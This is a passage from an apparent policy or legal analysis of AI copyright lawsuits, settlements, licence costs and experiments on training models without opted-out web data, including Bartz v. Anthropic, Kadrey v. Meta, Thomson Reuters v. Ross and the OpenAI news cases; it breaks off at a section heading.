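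Alsup held, however, that Anthropic's keeping the pirated books in a general-purpose library was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed either part of the ruling. The ruling did not address whether Claude's outputs infringed copyright, because the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.

Lawyers disagree about whether piracy should be a separate question. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that courts should consider a developer's use of "unsavory sources" under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. It would then matter mainly because the developer had avoided paying for a copy. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. That position poses a much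 greater legal risk to developers because it could make the training unlawful as well as the library of pirated copies.

Under Alsup's approach, a developer that can afford to buy one copy of each book can still train its next model on the same text. It has to change where it gets its books, and it may owe a large sum for those it took earlier.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models. Meta had also taken books from shadow libraries. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had paid too little attention to the market. He said that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

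This is the theory of market dilution, and Chhabria expected it to "often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor" and therefore the fair use question. It did not help these authors because they offered so little evidence of it. They relied more on other harms, including the loss of licence fees they could have charged Meta. Both Alsup and Chhabria rejected the argument about licence fees as circular. A developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair, so a court cannot assume the fee was due when deciding whether the use was fair.

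Chhabria said his ruling did not mean that Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments". Contreras summarises the holding as "usually not fair use", with a win for Meta "due to poor lawyering". The case was not a class action, so the ruling affects the rights of only the thirteen authors who sued. As of July 2026, the fair use ruling had not gone to an appeals court, and the district court had scheduled a trial on other issues.

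The Copyright Alliance told Dorrell that Chhabria had "basically provided a roadmap" for future plaintiffs. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, doubted this. He said copyright is not meant to protect creators from competition, and he expected courts to concentrate on whether a use is transformative. Sag calls the harms "speculative" and collective, and thinks they are a poor fit for individual rights. That poor fit seems to be the theory's main practical weakness. A novelist may be able to show that she is losing readers to AI-written novels, but she would probably lose just as many if the model had been trained only on other people's novels, so it is hard to see what the developer's copying of her book added to the harm.

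If higher courts accept the market dilution theory, it could slow developers more than Judge Alsup's ruling on piracy. A developer can avoid piracy by buying books and can block verbatim copying with a filter, but neither step stops a model from writing new novels that compete with old ones. The developer would have to license the books, remove them from its training data, or restrict what the model writes. Evidence of market harm would also differ by genre, so a developer might lose a case about romance novels and win one about scientific monographs.

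In his ruling, Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright decisions would stop AI. He wrote that companies expecting to earn billions or trillions of dollars would find a way to pay copyright holders if they needed the works as badly as they said. He did not test this prediction against any company's accounts, but it is close to the possibility that the claims only raise costs.

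### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Ross, a legal research company, let lawyers search case law by asking questions in plain language. It answered with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. Ross competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' established research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of single legal points in an opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises.

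Ross had to teach its program which passages answer which questions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the opinion she wrote for the appeals court, explains how it did this:

1. Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions.
2. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, which gave them "an easy way" to frame a question.
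3. They labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great ones were most often the passages that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. Ross converted the memos into a form that its program could learn from.

The finished product showed users only public judicial opinions, never headnotes, but it had been trained partly on choices made by Westlaw's editors.

An expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared them one by one and concluded that any reasonable juror would have to find that the writers had copied 2,243 of them. In February 2025 he ruled that this was infringement and not fair use. The ABA Journal noted that he had changed his mind since an earlier decision in the case. The parties then asked the Third Circuit to decide, before the rest of the case went ahead, whether the headnotes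 were original enough for copyright and whether Ross had used them fairly.

Ross lost on both questions. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes had the necessary "creative spark". On the first fair use factor, Ross argued that it had put the headnotes to a new use, as training material that no customer read. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court accepted this was "arguably" a slight difference. But both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

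Ross relied on two groups of older cases. In the Google Books case, Google had scanned entire libraries, but its search tool had a different purpose from reading and might lead people to buy the books. In several software cases, programmers had to copy code to reach the unprotected parts that make programs work together. Ross did not have to copy anything, since it could have written its questions from the free opinions, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying."

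Ross also pointed out that it had used less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes. The court answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. Thomson Reuters won most easily on the market factor. Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped that customers would switch, and some law firms did. The judges ruled against Ross despite its warning that doing so would stall AI development.

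### How far Ross reaches

On a narrow reading, the decision has little to do with frontier models. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's program created no new expression. Bibas had also limited his trial court ruling, writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today". A frontier developer can also argue that its model does thousands of things that no single book does, and that it had no free substitute for the works it copied. Sag argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. A developer that proved this would have the necessity argument that Ross lacked, but that argument would be weaker if a competitor trained an equally good model on openly licensed data.

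Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance reads the decision more broadly in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Brinsa agrees that it is not a ruling on ChatGPT, but he expects its method to spread. The judges asked what the finished product was for, and the intermediate training step did not give the copying a new purpose. Lawyers expect litigants to test this reasoning almost immediately in the pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

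Others think the court got it wrong. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea. There may be few short, accurate ways to state a point of law. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, written after Bibas's earlier ruling, Sag (2025) called the line between Ross and generative AI "murky" and argued that Bibas had ignored comparable cases in which courts allowed copying, such as those on plagiarism detection software.

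The narrow reading seems to fit a general-purpose model trained on novels better, because a novel and a chatbot serve different purposes, whereas two legal search engines serve the same one. The broad reading is a more serious threat to products built for one profession, especially those trained on that profession's reference works. A developer that lost such a case could withdraw the product or license the material, and neither would necessarily delay research on its next general model.

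News falls somewhere in between. People ask chatbots about current events partly so they don't have to read a newspaper, and the largest pending case is about this substitution.

### The pending case against OpenAI

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 about a dozen such cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan as a single proceeding, In re OpenAI. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. As of mid-November Stein had not ruled.

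OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say that training is unlicensed copying that produces competing products. In October the news organisations urged Stein not to rule that training on their work is fair use, saying that the companies want to copy entire articles freely (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). The Times has evidence that ChatGPT can repeat the paper's articles almost word for word under certain conditions. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Dorrell that this evidence makes the paper's case stronger than many of the others.

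Both sides have precedents to cite in New York. The Google Books decision came from the appeals court that reviews Stein's rulings, and Sag argues that Alsup and Chhabria merely applied the approach courts have taken to this kind of copying for two decades. On his account, copying that does not deliver an author's expression to a new audience is fair unless it significantly harms the market. The Copyright Alliance replies that the Supreme Court undermined that approach in 2023, in a case about the Andy Warhol Foundation licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The court held that the portrait's new expression was not enough to make the licensing fair, because the portrait served the same purpose as the photograph it was based on.

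The publishers may also have more success than the authors did in California in arguing that lost licence fees count as harm. Both briefs cite a 1994 decision by the same New York appeals court about Texaco, an oil company that had photocopied journal articles for its scientists. The judges counted the lost fees as harm because publishers already had a workable system for selling photocopying licences. The Copyright Alliance argues that robust markets for AI training licences now exist. Sag disagrees, arguing that a company may sign a licence to get access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, and that such deals do not establish a broader market.

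On 6 November Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outsiders. OpenAI had already published excerpts from 20 that favoured fair use, including one from the US government. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. Rijo reports that it considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. If Stein agreed, OpenAI would have to change that feature but could go on training as before.

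The case has burdened OpenAI even without a ruling. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered its in-house lawyers to hand over internal messages about training datasets the company had deleted, Law360 reported. Searching old messages costs money and could turn up damaging evidence, but it occupies lawyers more than the people who train models.

### The number of suits

Plaintiffs keep filing suits while these questions remain unsettled. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), a page the site keeps updating, listed 47 US copyright suits against AI companies on 12 August 2025. The site's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) showed 65 on 5 December 2025, and its *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) showed 138 on 29 August 2026. The total therefore more than doubled in under nine months, with about eight new suits a month. Harfield's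 *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports another eight filed that month, so the pace seems to have held.

The total overstates the pressure on frontier developers. It includes cases that have since been settled or dismissed, and many of the defendants, such as Adobe, Roblox and the study-aid company Quizlet, do not build frontier models. Some plaintiffs have filed several cases. Ted Entertainment, for example, has separate suits against Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Snap. Record companies and publishers have also sued the shadow library Anna's Archive, which does not develop AI.

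However, a developer that settles one suit can still face others. The map lists about a dozen more against Anthropic, several of them brought by music companies, whose songs the settlement with book authors did not cover.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of AI copyright lawsuits* listed 107 suits worldwide in February 2026, but only seven decisions on AI training. That month, the law firm Morrison Foerster predicted in *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) that the number of cases might peak during the year and that final answers were unlikely before it ended. The firm saw judges moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours developers, but disagreeing sharply on other issues. More suits mean more legal bills and more chances that a judge will rule against a developer, but they are not evidence that plaintiffs are winning.

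### Orders that could stop a model

If a developer loses, how quickly it can continue AI development depends heavily on what the judge orders. An injunction could range from barring further copying of named books to taking a model off the market. The US Copyright Act also allows a judge, as part of a final judgment, to order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to make them.

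An order to destroy pirated files is straightforward, but it does not affect the models. To get an order covering the weights, a plaintiff would probably need evidence that the model has memorised the works. Developers would respond that extracting a passage with hundreds of carefully designed prompts does not show what ordinary users get. Sag similarly thinks that courts deciding fair use should judge outputs "under realistic conditions".

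None of the cases described here has produced an order that stopped a frontier developer from training or forced it to destroy a model. The Bartz settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but let it keep its models. Meta won the fair use ruling in Kadrey. The Third Circuit was not reviewing a remedy in Ross, and a ban on Ross's product would have achieved little because the company had shut the product down in 2021. Stein has not reached the question.

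A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, so it could take effect much sooner than an order issued after trial. Music publishers asked for one in 2024 to stop Anthropic from training on their song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, mainly because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair.

That requirement is awkward for publishers, who want to win on the fourth factor by showing that a working market for training licences exists and that the developer is depriving them of fees. The better they prove this, the more easily the developer can argue that a fee would make up for the harm and that an injunction is unnecessary. Under the Supreme Court's test, a judge must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest, and taking a widely used model away from its customers would count heavily against an injunction on both. A large damages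 award therefore seems much more likely than an order to delete a frontier model. An injunction is most plausible where it would place little burden on the developer, for example by barring it from downloading more books from shadow libraries.

### What companies have had to change, and how long it took

So far, the rulings have required little change in how frontier developers train. After Bartz, a careful developer buys its books and keeps records of where each one came from. It also has good reason to filter out long verbatim passages, because evidence of copied output strengthens a plaintiff's case. After Ross, a developer building a product for a single profession has reason to be wary of training on a competitor's reference works. None of this requires a developer to train on less text. Companies may have dropped some disputed works out of caution, but that would rarely appear in a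 court ruling and would show up more clearly in their own accounts of their training data.

A lawsuit can stop a company without a judgment. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the suit, years before Bibas ruled against it. But Ross was a small start-up with one product, so its closure is very weak evidence of how litigation would affect a company with Anthropic's or Meta's income.

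The time cases take varies widely. Alsup ruled about ten months after the authors sued Anthropic, while Chhabria took almost two years. The Times has been waiting nearly three years for a decision on fair use. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and waited more than six years for the appeals court to rule, and the trial court still has to decide the rest of the case. Unless a judge grants a preliminary injunction, the developer can keep training during the case.

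Appeals make these cases much longer. The appeal in Ross took more than 19 months from Bibas's decision. If Stein rules in January 2027 and an appeal takes as long, the New York appeals court will decide in about August 2028, and the loser could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. By then OpenAI will have replaced the models in the Times's original complaint many times over. An order to destroy them would do the company almost no harm unless it also covered newer models trained on the same articles.

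## What settlements and licences cost compared with AI budgets

Judge Chhabria predicted in Kadrey that AI companies would find a way to pay copyright holders if they needed the works badly enough. The Bartz settlement is the largest test of that prediction so far. Such a payment slows a company more if it is large relative to the company's spending on compute, or if the company also has to give up its models.

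### The Bartz settlement

In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright owners of 482,460 books that it had downloaded from two shadow libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement is the largest in a copyright class action and comes to about $3,000 a book, four times the ordinary minimum of $750 in statutory damages. Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval that September, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

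Owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April 2026, a very high rate for a class action. Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they requested. This leaves $3,127 for each claimed book, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors and publishers normally split the money equally if their contract is still in force. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half should come to about $21 million.

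Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement in four instalments. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists $300 million by 2 October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by 25 September 2026 and $450 million by 25 September 2027. Three law firms and a class member filed appeals in August 2026, mostly over fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. The appeals may delay payments to authors.

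Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files and every copy made from them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve evidence. One objector asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models as well, but Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had said that none of its commercially released language models were trained on any part of the two collections. If that is true, destroying the files does not affect any version of Claude that customers use.

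That statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released. Alsup had found that Anthropic copied some subsets of the pirated books for training, and complained in August 2025 that the company was still "unable or unwilling" to say which ones. In any case, his fair use ruling already allowed the company to buy and scan books, so losing the files would not necessarily have delayed its next model.

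In return for the $1.5 billion, the owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but they granted no licence and can still sue over anything Claude writes or anything the company has done since 25 August 2025. Owners of 1,802 books opted out in time, and about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own suits. Even at the maximum of $150,000 a book, claims over those 1,802 books would be worth only $270 million.

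### Why Anthropic settled

A suit by three authors over their own books posed little threat to a company the size of Anthropic, but on 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class, letting them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Class members are bound by the result unless they opt out, so a single trial could settle hundreds of thousands of claims. Anthropic had downloaded about five million books from Library Genesis and two million from Pirate Library Mirror, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025). Multiplying seven million by $150,000 gives $1.05 trillion. Authors Alliance, which opposed certification, quoted a law professor who called this "business-ending liability".

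Anthropic made the same point to the courts. Three days before certification, it warned of "hundreds of billions of dollars in potential liability", as MediaPost's *Anthropic Presses For Fast Appeal In Copyright Fight* reports. On 24 July it asked Alsup to pause the case while it appealed. It called certification a "death-knell situation" that might force it to settle however strong its defence was, and said the damages were "potentially business-threatening". It also said it was the smallest of the companies facing such suits over language models. A week later it told the appeals court that it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

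The pressure came partly from the rules on appeals. To delay payment while it appeals, a company that loses at trial usually has to post a bond for the amount of the judgment. If it cannot afford the bond, it may go bankrupt before a higher court can correct any mistake.

In his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), Alsup called this a "doomsday calculation" that assumed Anthropic would lose badly at every stage. If the company did lose big, he wrote, "it will be because what it did wrong was also big". Two days later Anthropic asked the appeals court for an emergency stay. Before the end of the month, it signed the outline of a settlement. The trial had been set for 1 December.

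Anthropic's statements deserve some scepticism, because a company asking for a pause has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious harm. But the size of the payment makes the fear easier to believe. Damages for the 482,460 books eventually on the list could have run from $362 million at the ordinary minimum to $72.4 billion at the maximum. Anthropic paid about 2% of the maximum. A company that saw even a 2% chance of owing the maximum would have had reason to pay that much, and more reason if owing it meant bankruptcy.

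This kind of pressure leads to payments much more readily than to limits on training. The authors' lawyers could threaten a ruinous damages award, but they could not threaten the models in the same way because Judge Alsup had already held that training on the books was fair use.

### Damages for 10.8 million articles

The same calculation gives even larger damages for the 10.8 million works in the news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, from $8.1 billion at $750 per work to $1.62 trillion at $150,000 per work. Nine regional newspapers have since brought a separate suit in which damages could exceed $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *Copyright pressure mounts as OpenAI battles over newspapers and pirate libraries*.

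The $8.1 billion and $1.62 trillion figures both assume that the publishers win and that every work on their list qualifies for a separate award, so neither is a forecast. OpenAI disputes that every work qualifies. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the works in its training data. The two sides also disagree about what counts as one work. US law treats a compilation's parts as a single work for statutory damages, so a court might make one award per newspaper issue instead of one per article.

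The New York Times bases its claim on 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. A daily newspaper prints roughly 35,000 issues in that time, so counting by issue instead of by article would divide the damages by about 170.

| What the court counts | At $750 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All 10.8 million asserted works | $8.1 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| The 6.3 million works said to be in the training data | $4.7 billion | $945 billion |
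| The Times's articles only | $4.5 billion | $905 billion |
| The Times's issues only (about 35,000) | $26 million | $5.3 billion |

Registration rules could reduce the total further. An owner can generally claim statutory damages only for a work registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. In Bartz, excluding duplicates and works that lacked a standard book number or did not meet the registration rules reduced about seven million downloaded files to 482,460 books, or 7%. The proportion could be quite different for newspapers, since a large publisher may register its issues routinely.

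The court also has wide discretion over the sum. An innocent infringer can owe as little as $200 a work, while awards above $30,000 a work require wilful infringement, which is hard to prove against a company that reasonably believed its copying was fair use. The US government's support for OpenAI's fair use defence should help OpenAI argue that its belief was reasonable. In her order, Martínez-Olguín quotes Alsup's observation that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases, and notes that a verdict of many billions might violate the defendant's constitutional right to due process.

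The minimum award, $8.1 billion, is therefore a more useful guide than the maximum, $1.62 trillion, although it could still be too high. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The minimum would take 6.6% of that money, which would be painful but affordable. The maximum is nearly twice the company's valuation, so the publishers could never collect it.

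### Settlements and licences as a share of spending

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is much smaller relative to the company's revenue now than when it was signed. In August 2025, it equalled almost 30% of annualised revenue, which was a little over $5 billion. By February 2026, the company reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, which reduced the share to 11%. Anthropic also raised $30 billion that month, 20 times the settlement.

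Compute spending is the better comparison for research. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and other infrastructure from July to September 2026. If Anthropic paid the second instalment promptly after final approval, it paid the authors $750 million in those three months, or about 8% of that spending. The entire settlement equals about two weeks of spending at that rate. If spending keeps growing fourfold each year, the last instalment of $450 million will be only about 1% of it in the third quarter of 2027.

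Licences have been cheaper still. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a five-year agreement between OpenAI and the Journal's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. Reuters reported that Google's agreement with Reddit was worth about $60 million a year. The Journal also reported that Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to license its articles.

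| Payment | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz settlement, $1.5 billion | Anthropic's compute bill, July to September 2026 (almost $10 billion) | about 15% |
| Two Bartz instalments, $750 million | The same compute bill | about 8% |
| Bartz settlement, $1.5 billion | Anthropic's fundraising in February 2026 ($30 billion) | 5% |
| News Corp licence, about $50 million a year | OpenAI's revenue at its March 2026 rate ($24 billion a year) | 0.2% |
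| New York Times licence, up to $25 million a year | Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 (about $200 billion) | 0.01% |

Some of these comparisons understate the costs relative to AI budgets. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses as well as data centres, for example, and a company that licenses one newspaper may have to license many others. But even 20 agreements the size of News Corp's would cost OpenAI only about 4% of its revenue at the March rate.

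The price per work is clearer for books. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a title to let a technology company train on their books for three years, with another $2,500 going to HarperCollins. If a developer licensed all 482,460 books in the Bartz settlement at $5,000 each, it would pay $2.4 billion, or about $800 million a year. That is 2% of what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its recent rate. The price might rise if courts rejected the fair use defence, since owners would then know that the developer could not lawfully train on their books without a licence.

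The agreements made so far are a biased sample. A company signs a licence when the price is acceptable and can otherwise rely on fair use, so the known deals are bound to look affordable. They also cover owners who are easy to find and negotiate with. Millions of people who wrote blog posts and forum comments have no agent or publisher, and obeying a rule that required their permission could cost far more than an estimate based on these deals.

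### What investors have been told

Anthropic's fundraising is evidence that the threat of a huge judgment does not drive investors away. On 2 September 2025, less than six weeks after telling Alsup that damages could threaten its business, it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The investors may have known that a settlement was close, since the two sides had agreed on its outline in August, but they invested more than eight times its cost while suits by music publishers and others remained open.

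Share-offering documents are a less reliable guide to how much a company expects to lose. A company selling shares in the United States has to warn buyers about significant risks, but it does not have to say how likely each one is, and a long list protects it if something goes wrong. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. The warning shows that the company considers such a loss possible, but not how likely it thinks the loss is. The same is true of warnings about copyright damages.

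Opponents can also quote these documents in court. OpenAI has used the financial reports of Ziff Davis, one of the publishers suing it, to argue that ChatGPT has not harmed the publisher's market. According to PPC Land, OpenAI pointed out that Ziff Davis did not name generative AI as a material risk in its 2025 annual report. (In August 2026 Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell.) AI companies have good reason to keep their own warnings to investors general, because plaintiffs could similarly use a company's statement that it expected to lose a copyright case.

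### What it would cost to pay every writer

Settlements and licences cover only a small part of the text that models learn from. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write all of that text from scratch. For each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they compared this cost with the cost of training the model, which covered hardware, energy and, for a few models, staff.

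This estimate of the text's price is deliberately low. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that leaves no time for thought or research, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. An hour's work therefore produces 1,800 words, and a thousand words cost $2.14. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $85,560, although its publisher spent $32 million producing the 15th edition, before printing.

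Even at these prices, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model in the study. It cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. (The paper's abstract gives a range of only 10 to 1,000 times.) Kandpal and Raffel also found that the text cost more than 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers they compared, including three for which it exceeded total revenue.

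Those revenue figures are now out of date. At Kandpal and Raffel's estimated price, a dataset of 10 trillion words, a plausible size for a frontier model, would cost $21 billion. Anthropic spends about that much on compute and infrastructure in half a year at its recent rate. Paying that for text would be a serious burden, but the company could reuse the text for later models. The Bartz settlement paid copyright owners about 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's estimate for a novel, and at that rate 10 trillion words would cost more than $400 billion.

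Replacement cost is the weakest part of the estimate as a guide to what developers might have to pay. The writers have already written the text, usually for some other reason, and can license it to more than one developer. Someone who spent two hours on a blog post might accept a few cents for its use in training, and ten developers could share the cost of paying more. The method also gives every word the same price, although a dataset may contain advertising copy and public-domain books as well as original research. These objections mostly suggest that the real price would be lower. But the *Britannica* example suggests a higher price for carefully researched work, as does the New York Times, which spends close to $2 billion a year on about half a million works, or $4,000 each.

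Kandpal and Raffel discuss a more basic objection, that nobody may owe the writers anything. A software engineer who learns a technique from a blog post and earns a promotion does not owe the blogger a share of the raise. On this view, a model also learns from what it reads and produces something new, much as Alsup argued in Bartz. Kandpal and Raffel reply that companies build lucrative products from an enormous amount of other people's work and should compensate those people. Their argument is moral, and a court could accept the fair use defence without rejecting it.

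No current lawsuit would make a developer pay everyone whose work it trained on. Most people who write on the web never register their work, so they cannot claim statutory damages, and few could prove a loss large enough to justify a suit. Kandpal and Raffel point out that web pages rarely include machine-readable information about who wrote them, let alone how to pay those people. They suggest royalties instead of upfront payment, which would tie the cost to a model's revenue and leave more money for compute at the start.

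A developer that faced such a bill would reconsider how much text to buy. Developers now mostly treat text as free, but Kandpal and Raffel propose working out the best way to divide a fixed budget between text and compute. They cite an experiment in which training on the same text four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text. A developer could therefore buy perhaps a quarter as much text and train on it four times, which would cut the $21 billion bill to about $5 billion.

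## Experiments on training models without the disputed data

Taking text away from a developer slows its research only if the remaining text produces a worse model. Researchers can test this by training pairs of models that differ only in their data, although nearly all the models compared this way so far are small.

The experiments differ widely in what they remove. Some drop only the websites that have opted out of AI training, which is roughly what the EU's text-and-data-mining exception requires of a commercial developer. Others keep only openly licensed data, as a developer might have to do if US courts rejected fair use altogether and copyright owners refused to sell licences.

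### How much of the web refuses AI crawlers

Website owners usually opt out with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers (programs that download web pages) should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Common Crawl complies, but it checks the file only when it visits a site, so a page it collected in 2018 stays in the archive even if the owner opted out in 2024.

Blocking of AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023. The best-known audit is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers. Citing that audit, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss from obeying the restrictions of April 2024 at 5–7% of the tokens in three widely used web datasets. Applying the restrictions of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, removed 8% of its tokens.

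That 8% is skewed by subject, since the sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and technology, and health. Among the 50 largest, medical sites such as WebMD accounted for about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for newspapers and other news sites.

A newer count, *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), covers websites in central Europe. In a sample from Slovakia's domain registry, about 4.3% of the sites that responded had opted out. The rate was 2.9% for sites on Common Crawl's lists and 4.8% for the rest, because sites that block Common Crawl rarely get onto them. Earlier counts that relied on those lists were therefore probably too low.

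In the same sample, 30% of the opt-outs came from default settings chosen by website software suppliers. Some of the site owners may not know that they have opted out, and a single supplier could opt many sites in or out by changing its default.

The Slovak figure counts sites and the earlier figures count tokens, so it does not show that blocking has declined since 2025. A site count gives a bakery's home page the same weight as a national newspaper. Both methods also miss owners who forbid AI training in their terms of service but not in robots.txt. Still, in all of these figures, robots.txt opt-outs close off less than a tenth of the text or sites.

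### What obeying the opt-outs costs

Fan and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of text. One was trained on the full FineWeb-Edu dataset and the other on a version without the opted-out pages. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and common sense, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. The biggest difference on any one test was 5.3 points in favour of the second model, which is far more likely to be noise than a benefit of removing the pages.

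The next experiment also removed data from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This cut another 4% of the tokens, and the average hardly changed, at 42.6%. The model did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time.

Fan and colleagues think other sites fill the gap by republishing the news. They searched the training data for runs of 50 words that also appear on the New York Times website, and found them in 0.354% of documents before removing the opted-out sites and 0.267% afterwards, so most of the overlap remained. A publisher that blocks every AI crawler therefore keeps only some of its text out of a model, and a developer that obeys every robots.txt file could still be sued over articles republished on other sites.

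The measured losses in performance were narrow. The compliant model was worse on facts drawn from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. It also knew slightly less about the Times's reporting. On multiple-choice questions about the newspaper's articles, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 27.5% and the other model scored 28.9%.

Excluding disputed data had its clearest effect in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Adding those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Scores on tests unrelated to the added text also moved by about a point. The medical gains were larger than that, so the effect is probably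 real, though small. A developer that wanted to train on these sites could try to license them, and licences have so far cost little compared with compute.

The same Swiss universities then applied the opt-outs to a much larger project. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They checked the current robots.txt files of the largest English and non-English sites, up to a million of each, and deleted opted-out pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. They also left a small share of tokens out of the training signal so that the models could not learn to recite long passages.

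On six tests of language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5%, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 69.8%. Apertus did less well on MMLU, an exam-style test covering dozens of academic subjects. Apertus scored 65.2%, while OLMo 2, an open model less than half its size, scored 71.9%.

None of this measures how much the opt-outs reduced performance, because nobody trained a second Apertus on the full data. About 40% of its text is not in English, which could easily have lowered its English scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also suspect that they set the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) too low for the larger model. Still, Apertus shows that a developer can respect opt-outs and match a well-known model of similar size from the year before.

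### Training only on openly licensed text

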